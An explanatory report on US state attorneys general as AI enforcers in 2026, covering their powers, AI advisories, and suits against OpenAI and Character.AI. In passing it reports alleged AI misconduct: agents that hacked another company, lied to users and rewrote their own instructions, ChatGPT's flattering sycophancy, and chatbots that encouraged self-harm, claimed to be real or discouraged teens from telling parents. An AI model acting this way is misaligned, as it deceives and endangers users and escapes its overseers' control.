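# State attorneys general as the main enforcers of AI rules in the United States in 2026

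## The office of state attorney general and its powers

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state, who investigates and sues on the state's behalf, defends it against lawsuits and advises its government on the law. In 2026 AGs sued and investigated a growing number of companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute, and the White House was trying, under an executive order of December 2025, to hold back states that had written their own. Most of the AGs' cases relied on generally applicable laws, which cover AI companies without singling them out. Many of these laws, such as those against deceptive selling or discrimination, are decades old.

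### Who holds the office

Every state has an attorney general (AG), as do the District of Columbia and five US territories, for a total of 56. Voters elect the AG in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. Maine's legislature chooses its AG by secret ballot, and Tennessee's supreme court appoints one. MultiState, a government-relations firm, explains that elected AGs answer to voters and can pursue an independent agenda, while appointed AGs answer to whoever appointed them. Elected AGs quite often belong to a different party from their governor, and the governor usually cannot order them to leave a company alone. The law firm Benesch, in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), says that officials who face elections have a reason to act early on matters voters care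 about, even where legal standards are unsettled.

State legislatures control AGs' budgets. Illinois gave its AG's office $85.7 million for fiscal year 2026, up 22.4%, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), and many lawyers leaving federal agencies have joined the offices of Democratic AGs. Some AGs stretch their budgets by hiring private law firms in exchange for a share of any money recovered. Indiana barred such fees in 2023, MultiState notes, and several other states require legislators to oversee the larger contracts.

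The president appoints the US Attorney General to run the federal Department of Justice, and state AGs do not report to that department. Most state AGs are also not prosecutors in the everyday sense. According to Lama's *State Attorneys General* (2019), a presentation for the AGs' association, only Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island place local prosecutors inside the AG's office, and AGs elsewhere may have little criminal jurisdiction. State AGs usually act against companies by filing civil lawsuits.

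An AG also differs from a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency. A regulator may write rules, grant licences or inspect firms within the field that a statute assigns to it. An AG can draw on all of a state's law but mostly acts case by case, after something has gone wrong. There are exceptions. The Massachusetts AG, for example, issues consumer-protection regulations and now applies them to AI. AGs also represent state agencies in court, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do*, so the regulator may be the AG's client.

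### Suing for the public: parens patriae

A private plaintiff sues for compensation for their own injury, while an AG represents the state and its residents collectively and does not give individuals legal advice. Someone who complains to the AG about a chatbot does not become a client and cannot stop the AG from settling or dropping the matter.

When a state sues on behalf of its residents, the legal basis is often parens patriae, a state's standing (the right to bring a case) to protect their well-being. The Latin means "parent of the country", according to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by Leagle. The phrase historically referred to the ruler's care for people who could not look after themselves, but the American doctrine is now very different.

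The modern test for when a state can sue on behalf of its residents comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982). Puerto Rico sued Virginia apple growers who had advertised for temporary pickers and then refused to hire most of the Puerto Ricans who applied. The trial court dismissed the case because it concerned only 787 temporary jobs in a population of close to three million. The appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court agreed that Puerto Rico could sue. The Court required a state to have a "quasi-sovereign" interest of its own, apart from the interests of particular private parties. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the physical and economic health of residents qualifies, but the state must show more than injury to an identifiable group. It cannot simply litigate individuals' personal claims for them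 (Competition Policy International, 2019).

Lawsuits by those individuals do not necessarily prevent a state from suing too. In 2022, in litigation over generic drug prices, a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that parallel private suits did not stop states from seeking a court order against the companies. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Court Affirms States Parens Patriae Standing in Antitrust Case* quotes the passage in which the court distinguished the states' interest in a fair marketplace from a private litigant's interest in damages. On the same reasoning, a state can sue an AI company over conduct for which users or their families have already sued it.

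Consumer-protection statutes generally give AGs an express power to sue, so they rely on the parens patriae doctrine mainly where no statute grants that power.

### From complaint to judgment

A case may begin with a consumer's complaint, a news report or a tip from another AG's office, and it can move quickly. In January 2026 California's AG, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into nonconsensual sexually explicit images that people had made with Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes the letter he sent the company within days, on 16 January. A cease and desist letter is a demand from the AG, not a court order, but it puts the company on notice, so the company cannot easily claim ignorance later.

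The next step is usually a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents or testimony that an AG issues before any lawsuit. The recipient can ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside, but more often its lawyers negotiate the scope with the AG's staff. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) advises companies to start negotiating early. It warns that AGs typically ask for a great deal and have wide discretion over which conduct to challenge and which state laws to use. An inquiry that opens over one advertisement can therefore turn into a case about data handling. A demand is not evidence of wrongdoing, since AGs send them to find out whether they have a case.

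Some inquiries end there, often without any announcement. Others lead to a settlement or a lawsuit. In an example from outside AI, Texas AG Ken Paxton sent civil investigative demands to two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, and sued one of them in May 2026. Gibson Dunn reports that Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia filed parallel suits the same day. The document that opens a lawsuit, also called a complaint, contains allegations. The company can answer them and ask the judge to dismiss the case before the state has to prove them.

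Many suits settle. In a consent judgment, the parties agree on terms and a court enters them as its own order, so a company that breaks the terms risks punishment for contempt of court. New York's AG also uses an out-of-court agreement called an "assurance of discontinuance". Cleary Gottlieb cites one from 2025, worth $200 million, with the cryptocurrency company Galaxy Digital. Companies commonly settle without admitting the allegations, which leaves open whether they broke the law.

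Settling a private lawsuit can also end an AG's case. In May 2025 New York's AG, Letitia James, sued Capital One over savings accounts, after the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped a similar case. Customers had also brought a class action. When the bank proposed to settle it, James led a bipartisan group of 18 AGs that told the court the deal gave customers too little. The court approved a revised settlement of $425 million in April 2026, and James announced that she would drop the state's suit.

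If the two sides don't settle, the case goes to trial. Trials are slow and expensive for both sides, but they do happen. New Mexico, for example, won a verdict against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### What an AG can win

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending, which is useful to an AG who believes a product is hurting people now. A civil penalty is money a company pays the state as punishment. Statutes commonly set it per violation, so the theoretical maximum for a product with millions of users can be very large. Restitution returns money to the people who lost it. In 2019, 48 states and the District of Columbia obtained about $500 million in borrower relief and other concessions from Career Education Corporation, a for-profit college company.

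Settlement amounts vary widely. In May 2025 Texas announced a $1.375 billion privacy settlement with Google. Two months later California announced its largest settlement to date under the state's consumer privacy act, $1.55 million with the health website Healthline. A payment of $1.55 million would be negligible for a large AI developer, but the conditions attached to a settlement may well cost more. Cleary Gottlieb observes that settlements under the California act have typically forced substantial changes to products or marketing.

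### The laws available against AI

AGs can draw on several families of law.

- UDAP statutes, the state laws against unfair or deceptive acts and practices in trade, cover false claims about an AI product and, in many states, harmful ways of designing or selling it.
- Civil-rights laws forbid discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and credit, whether a person or a program makes the decision.
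- Privacy, data-security and biometric laws govern how companies collect personal data, use it to train models and protect it from theft.
- Antitrust laws forbid competitors to fix prices, including through shared software.
- Licensing laws reserve work such as medicine for people who hold a licence.
- Public nuisance allows a state to ask a court to end an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public.
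- Criminal law is open to those AGs whose states let them prosecute.
- Some federal statutes, on consumer finance for example, let state AGs enforce them alongside federal agencies.
- AI-specific laws, which name AI systems or their developers and put duties on them, exist only in states that have passed them.

State consumer-protection laws can differ in the conduct they cover. New York's attorney general could use the state's main consumer-protection law only against deceptive conduct until the FAIR Act extended it to "unfair" and "abusive" conduct in February 2026.

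### The advisories on existing law

Before most of the current lawsuits, several AGs published their view that these laws already covered AI. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2024) issued its *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection...* on 16 April 2024. Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024) called it the first such guidance to businesses from any state AG. The advisory's central claim is that state law applies to AI to the same extent as to any other product. A supplier may not advertise a function that the system lacks, or call a system fully automated when people do part of the work. The office also considers it deceptive to make untested claims that a system is free from bias or as accurate as a human, or to sell a system that works in testing but is not robust enough for the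 real world.

To support this, AG Andrea Campbell's staff cited rules and precedents about very different products. One is a 1999 decision on handgun regulations, in which the state's highest court wrote about hidden dangers that an average user cannot detect. A company would attack the analogy by arguing that a language model's errors are nothing like a defect in a gun.

Oregon followed on 24 December 2024 with *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's...* (2024). In it, AG Ellen Rosenblum conceded that the state might have no laws titled "AI", but argued that its trade-practices, privacy and equality acts applied anyway. Her office went further than Massachusetts on disclosure, writing that a company may break the law by not telling buyers and users that its product regularly generates false information, if the company knows or has reason to know this. If courts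 accepted that reading, it would affect nearly every seller of chatbots.

On 9 January 2025, New Jersey Attorney General Matthew Platkin announced guidance limited to the state's Law Against Discrimination. An employer or landlord may be liable for a discriminatory tool that another company developed, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025). Four days later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued two advisories, one of them for health care. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025) quotes him as saying that the state's economy "is not the wild west". The advisories covered older law and also, as CSAC's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Artificial Intelligence Legal Advisories* (2025) confirms, AI laws that had taken effect on 1 January.

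The most recent of the five is a memorandum that Connecticut AG William Tong released on 25 February 2026, covering the state's civil-rights, privacy, trade-practices and antitrust laws. In the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he cites the Grok images as proof that AI can do significant harm. The memorandum is 11 pages long, according to *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026) from CBIA, a Connecticut business association. It does not cover criminal statutes, but Tong says they might also apply, according to EPIC's *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026).

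These advisories give the opinions of the officials who would bring the cases, and they do not bind courts. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) is the most explicit about this, stating in a footnote that it imposes no new requirements and does not prejudge any particular set of facts. An advisory does give an AG an answer to a company that claims it had no warning. All five came from Democrats, but Gibson Dunn lists AI among the few issues on which AGs of both parties have aligned.

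Benesch claimed on 22 June 2026 that state attorneys general, not federal regulators, were leading AI enforcement under existing consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws. The firm sells advice to companies worried about such enforcement, so its claim should be checked against the actual cases.

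## Deceptive claims about what AI can do and how safe it is

Nine states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, between June and October 2026. The suits rely mainly on ordinary consumer-protection law, and a central accusation in each is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while knowing of serious dangers. OpenAI says it has built strong protections into the product. None had reached trial by mid-October.

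### What counts as deception

Most states use some version of a test that the FTC set out in 1983. Under that test, a company deceives consumers if it makes a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a person acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning it would probably affect what the person buys or does. Florida's supreme court adopted a close variant in 2003 that refers to the consumer's "detriment" instead of materiality.

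The AG does not have to find anyone who believed the claim. Courts judge an advertisement by its overall impression, so a company can deceive with words that are literally true. If a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, such as teenagers, courts consider how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

States differ on what the AG must prove about the company's state of mind. Iowa's AG can get an injunction or refunds without showing that the company knew a claim was false, that anyone relied on it or that anyone lost money. For an omission, however, Iowa's AG must show that the company intended others to rely on it. Idaho requires proof that the company knew, or with due care should have known, that it was acting deceptively. Colorado requires knowledge or recklessness for many of the deceptive practices it lists. Florida requires no proof of intent to find deception,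 but it imposes civil penalties only for "willful" violations, which include cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

Reliance and injury matter more when consumers sue for themselves than when an attorney general sues. In Texas, for example, a consumer who sues over a deceptive statement must show that they relied on it and that it caused their loss, while the attorney general can sue over the same statement without showing either.

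Fraud is harder to prove than deception. Under the common law, the plaintiff must generally show that the defendant made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false or didn't care, and meant the victim to rely on it. The victim must also have relied on it and suffered a loss. A company that makes a misleading claim it sincerely believes can therefore break a consumer-protection statute without committing fraud. Florida has accused OpenAI of both, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists fraudulent misrepresentation among the state's claims. If Florida could prove only that OpenAI should have known its safety claims were misleading, it would lose on fraud but could still win on deception.

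### An advertised error rate: Texas and Pieces

Texas had already used its deception law against a seller of generative AI in 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' records for doctors and nurses, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Language models sometimes make things up, which is called hallucination, and the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. After an investigation, AG Ken Paxton's office alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about how accurate and safe the product was. The two sides settled that September.

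The error rate Pieces claimed depended on which errors it counted as severe, who looked for them, and what the 100,000 referred to (summaries, sentences or something else), and a hospital could not see those choices. If reviewers find no severe errors in a sample of n summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries, find no severe errors, and be sure they had missed none. Texas did not publish its own error rate, so it is unclear how far off the company's figure was, if it was off at all.

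The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that Texas filed in court. Whenever Pieces advertises a measure of this kind, it must either define the measure and explain the calculation, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must not mislead anyone about its products' accuracy or testing, and it must tell customers about harmful uses and misuses that it knows of or reasonably could know of. These terms last five years. Pieces paid no penalty, denied breaking the law and maintained that its rate was accurate, and no judge ruled on the dispute.

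Texas objected to a number that buyers couldn't evaluate, and these terms gave them the information they needed to evaluate it. The suits against OpenAI concern much vaguer statements, and the states want much more than better disclosure.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that the complaint begins with a screenshot of OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's parental controls, which includes the line "Built with safety in mind", and that the state responds "Not so."

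The rest of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) sets OpenAI's public statements against what the state says the company knew. These are some of the main ones:

| OpenAI's statement | Florida's allegation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | The controls work only if a family links its accounts, and even then they alert parents only in limited situations |
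| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI put products and revenue first and cut safety testing short |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT invents court cases and gives wrong medical and tax advice |
| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data-science tasks | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often gave inaccurate or dangerous answers |

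Florida also alleges that two OpenAI advertising campaigns did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. One showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and the other showed it helping a family tamale business with everything from pricing to mechanical repairs. OpenAI could point out that ChatGPT's own screen has long carried a notice that it can make mistakes. A court would have to decide whether that short notice corrects an impression the advertising has already created.

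Another allegation is that ChatGPT itself misleads people by using "I" and emotional language, which present it as having human characteristics. OpenAI could not fix this by rewriting its advertisements, because the alleged deception is in the product's ordinary responses.

The allegations about testing are easier to prove or disprove. Florida says that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before. OpenAI then allegedly cut months of safety evaluation to a single week, and Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. The state says that OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process was "squeezed". Florida also cites a promise to give 20% of the company's computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, and alleges that the team got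 1% to 2%. If that is true, OpenAI broke a specific promise, but it isn't clear that the promise affected anyone's decision to use ChatGPT.

Much of this evidence comes from journalism, especially an April 2026 *New Yorker* article that draws partly on unnamed sources. Florida would need documents and testimony to prove the same things in court. Some of the complaint's statistics are also weaker than they look. It cites a study in which about 45% of answers to questions about the news contained errors or misrepresentations, but that study covered several companies' AI assistants. Other studies it cites concern "AI chatbots like ChatGPT" and may not show much about ChatGPT in particular.

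OpenAI's own publications are better evidence, though they help both sides. In 2023 the company wrote in a technical report that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. In 2025 it admitted that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida uses such passages to show that OpenAI knew of the dangers. OpenAI can reply that it disclosed them, but a reasonable consumer does not usually read technical reports, which weakens that reply.

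The state connects all this to several deaths, including those of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and two people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to the complaint, the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about when the student union was busy. To win on deception, Florida has to prove that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead, but not that ChatGPT caused these deaths. Florida's consumer-protection act excludes claims for personal injury or death, which may be one reason the state added claims such as negligence and strict liability. Uthmeier has also opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI.

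Florida is asking for civil penalties, restitution and damages. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state also wants orders to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent.

Much of the early dispute was about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, and Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported in July that Florida was trying to return it to state court. Florida had prepared for this by stating in its complaint that it was bringing no federal claims. One count relies on the federal children's privacy law, but only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI,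 Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it would stop OpenAI from building new AI models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. This is a surprising request in a deception case, where the natural remedy is to make the company stop or correct any false statements about safety. An order against building new models better suits Florida's other claims, that ChatGPT is an unfair product and a public nuisance, so Uthmeier probably needs at least one of those claims to look strong.

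### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October 2026. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the lawsuits at the Iowa capitol with her counterparts from Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*). All eight attorneys general are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes.

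Iowa had been preparing since at least 29 April, when the Iowa Attorney General's Office requested permission, in the letter *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), to hire a private law firm to investigate and possibly sue OpenAI. The office recommended a contingent fee, so the firm's pay would depend on the outcome.

The suits resemble Florida's in many ways. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and seem compassionate, which leads people to trust it. They say it gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. These claims are mostly about the product's behaviour, but the states also claim deception, arguing that OpenAI knew about such risks and told the public something else.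 According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

Nebraska AG Mike Hilgers is suing OpenAI, which he accuses of marketing ChatGPT as safe for minors, according to Kleiber's *Nebraska AG Hilgers files lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging harm to children* (2026). KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the suit combines claims under two general consumer statutes and the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. Unlike the decades-old laws that AGs usually emphasise, the design code is recent. It covers online services that children use and is not specific to AI.

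The newest allegations concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company. The states accuse OpenAI of creating "cyberhacking agents" that broke into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho also mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI said it was reviewing what it calls misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to the July incident.

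The hacking is hard to turn into a consumer-protection claim because no advertisement misled the company that the agent hacked, and the agent did not hack ordinary ChatGPT users, such as students doing homework. The states therefore rely on OpenAI's statements about testing. If OpenAI told consumers that it tested its models properly, and the agents' behavior shows that it did not, those statements may have been false. The states would still have to show that chatbot users care about how the company tests its agents. Many probably do by now, but this argument is less direct than the one about teenagers.

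OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards and parental controls. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that on average they spend under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures don't address the states' main complaint, which is about a small number of long and dangerous conversations.

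The August changes could still matter a good deal because, as Fortune noted, all of the incidents in the complaints may predate the teen version. A state can seek penalties for a company's past statements even if the company has since improved its product, but a judge has less reason to order changes that the company has already made. The states reply that it is far from clear the new version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

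The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. At least some of them also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which cites Reuters.

An injunction has to be specific enough for the company to know what would violate it, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. OpenAI already uses AI to help develop AI, so the judge would also have to specify how much of that counts as a model improving itself. Federal law might also block such an order.

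OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did in similar cases, that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers and that the people who came to harm were in crisis before they used it. Both arguments work better against claims about ChatGPT's conversations than against claims about OpenAI's advertising. Forty-two states are jointly investigating the company, so more suits could follow.

### When is "safe" a factual claim?

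OpenAI can also argue that its statements were puffery, the legal term for praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Calling a coffee "the best in the world" is puffery, while saying it "contains no caffeine" is a factual claim because someone can test it. Calling a product "safe" can be either puffery or a factual claim.

Courts pay close attention to the words around a claim. In a suit brought by Pizza Hut, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but accepted that it became misleading when the company ran it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought. In 2015 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by taxi companies over Uber's claim that its rides were the "safest".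 Uber had advertised its background checks alongside the claim, and the judge thought a reasonable customer could conclude that its rides were measurably safer than taxi rides.

On this approach, OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" looks like puffery, because it describes an aspiration and it is difficult to say what would make it false. The "team of Ph.D. level experts" is probably puffery too, although customers may take a company more literally if it advertises specific abilities in medicine or tax. "Built with safety in mind" is closer to a factual claim. It is vague, but it appeared on a page for parents about particular controls, and a parent could reasonably take it to mean that those controls work. A claim that a model went through adequate safety testing is more factual still, especially if the company has published testing rules and did not follow them.

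A general assurance of safety can also be a misleading half-truth if the company has evidence of a specific danger and does not disclose it. New Mexico made this argument against Meta, accusing it of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties in 2026. The verdict does not bind courts in other states, but it shows that jurors may treat a broad assurance of safety as a claim of fact.

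OpenAI has a reasonable argument. Nobody thinks a "safe" car never crashes, and a product this popular would be involved in some terrible outcomes even if it were very safe. The states need to show what an ordinary parent understood "safe" to mean and that ChatGPT fell short of it. Listing tragedies won't be enough. Their best chance is probably to concentrate on OpenAI's claims about testing and parental controls, which are specific enough to be proved false.

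### What the penalties could add up to

Florida's act allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation, and the act gives no formula for this. The complaint lists five kinds of deceptive statement or omission. It also alleges that ChatGPT has "millions" of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. Taking 2 million and 20,000 as illustrative figures, the maximum would be:

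| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of statement or omission | 5 | $50,000 |
| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion |

The highest figure, $20 billion, is 400,000 times the lowest for the same conduct. It would be higher still if a court counted every time a user saw a deceptive statement. But a Florida court is unlikely to award $20 billion, because that is more than the roughly $18 billion Meta agreed to pay in August 2026 to settle the claims of nearly every state.

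In practice, courts can award far less than the maximum penalty, as they did in an older case from South Carolina. The state sued a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary over how it had promoted an antipsychotic drug. The trial judge counted each sample box, letter to a doctor and sales visit as a violation, for a total of 553,055. At the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been almost $2.8 billion. The judge set much lower amounts per violation and awarded $327 million. In 2015 the state's supreme court reduced this to $124 million, less than 5% of the maximum.

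Such a gap arises partly because the statutory figure is a ceiling, and judges usually consider how serious the conduct was, how much the company gained and what it can afford. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Florida would have to prove that the violations were wilful, and counting each user as a violation would be right only if every user saw a misleading claim, which is unlikely. New Mexico's $375 million award against Meta equals 75,000 violations at that state's maximum of $5,000 each, far fewer than the number of people there who use Facebook or Instagram.

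Maximum penalties differ among the states suing OpenAI. Idaho's consumer-protection act allows up to $5,000 per violation and Iowa's up to $40,000. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports demands of up to $50,000 per violation, the maximum under Nebraska's design code. A high maximum helps an AG even if no court imposes it, because a company deciding whether to settle has to consider the worst case. OpenAI has to do this for many lawsuits. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a blog post from Chat GPT Is Eating the World that tracks the litigation, counted around 80 injury and state lawsuits against the company in October.

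## Unfair practices, harmful chatbot design and unlicensed advice

Most states forbid "unfair" business practices as well as deceptive ones, so a company can be honest about a product and still break consumer law by selling it in a way that hurts people. This matters for chatbots because many of the harms that AGs describe come from the conversations themselves, regardless of the advertising. Kentucky and Utah have both sued over chatbots that teenagers use. Pennsylvania instead relied on a law that allows only licensed doctors to practice medicine.

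### What makes a practice unfair

Under the usual definition, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC adopted this definition in 1980, and Congress wrote it into federal law in 1994. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) sets out the nearly identical wording in New York's FAIR Act. The AG has to establish all three parts. In New York, only the AG can sue over unfairness, and consumers can sue only over deception.

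A substantial injury can be a small loss to many people or a serious danger to a few. Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, has more than 20 million monthly users, so a serious harm to one user in 100,000 would affect more than 200 people. The words "likely to cause" mean that an AG needn't wait for the harm to happen. A company can still dispute that its chatbot caused the harm, as OpenAI probably will.

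Whether people can avoid an injury depends on what they know and what choices they have. An adult who dislikes a chatbot can close the app, but a child may not see the danger, and a parent may not know that the conversation is happening. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that parents could not reasonably have avoided charges their children ran up inside "free" games from Amazon's app store, because many did not know the games could charge them.

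The benefits a company can claim depend heavily on which practice the AG challenges. If the AG challenges offering humanlike companions at all, the company can point to millions of people who enjoy them, including some who are lonely. If the AG challenges the lack of a working age check, the company has to explain how the public benefits from leaving one out. It could answer that adults keep more privacy when they don't have to prove their age, but this is a much smaller benefit. An AG therefore has good reason to define the practice narrowly.

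Some states, including Connecticut, use an older and broader test that the FTC has abandoned. Its three criteria are whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it causes substantial injury. A practice can be unfair without meeting all three. Other states have no general unfairness claim. Utah's consumer-sales act forbids deceptive and "unconscionable" practices, and a judge decides what is unconscionable, considering what the seller knew or had reason to know. Kentucky's statute forbids unfair practices but defines "unfair" as unconscionable, a word that courts generally keep for grossly one-sided or exploitative conduct.

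### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky AG Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot-harm case brought by any state.

In the Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), Coleman blames several features of the design. The characters imitate people closely and build emotional bonds with users. They sometimes insist they are real, contradicting the site's notices. Some were modelled on figures from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*. Until late 2025 the site checked a user's age only by asking for a date of birth. According to the state, its filters let through sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm, and parents had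 little way of finding out. Coleman also objects to the company training its model on children's conversations, which is mainly a privacy claim.

Most of the public evidence comes from other people's investigations. Kentucky relies on lawsuits by the families of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, and Juliana Peralta, who was 13. Both died by suicide after long and often sexual exchanges with characters on the site. The state cites a *60 Minutes* report that Peralta mentioned her suicidal intention 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. A journalist posing as a 16-year-old found a character that encouraged an extreme diet, and the site displayed a warning only afterwards.

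Neither child lived in Kentucky, and the public version of the complaint identifies no Kentucky child who was injured. This doesn't defeat the state's claim, but it makes the blacked-out passages important. They include chat excerpts and draw on documents the company handed over during the investigation under a confidentiality agreement. The families' cases will not establish the facts either, because Character.AI and Google, which licenses the company's technology, settled suits in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

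Kentucky has better public evidence about what the founders knew. Shazeer and De Freitas had both worked on conversational models at Google, which declined to release the models because of safety concerns. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and that the founders wanted to "launch as fast as we can". Many start-up founders say similar things. But if the two understood the danger to children and went ahead anyway, that would support a finding of unconscionable conduct and help Kentucky collect penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

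Coleman pleads almost every available form of unfairness. He calls Character.AI's conduct unconscionable, immoral, unethical, oppressive and contrary to public policy. He also argues that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Given Kentucky's definition of unfairness, the court will probably focus most on whether the company exploited children.

WKMS (2026), a Kentucky radio station, carried a response to the suit that promised to "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety". The company can point to a series of changes:

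- In October 2024 it added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when they type certain phrases.
- In December 2024 it limited the characters that minors could reach and promised more prominent disclaimers.
- In March 2025 it gave parents reports on how long their children spent with each character, though not on what they discussed.
- In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

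The last change came about six weeks before Kentucky sued and removed the feature behind most of the alleged harm. Kentucky replies that children can still get in with a false birthdate, that a newer feature called Stories shows them romantic and violent scenes, and that the company could reverse its changes at any time. The *60 Minutes* researchers got in with a false age after the company announced the ban. If it is still easy to get in this way, a court has a reason to order stronger protections.

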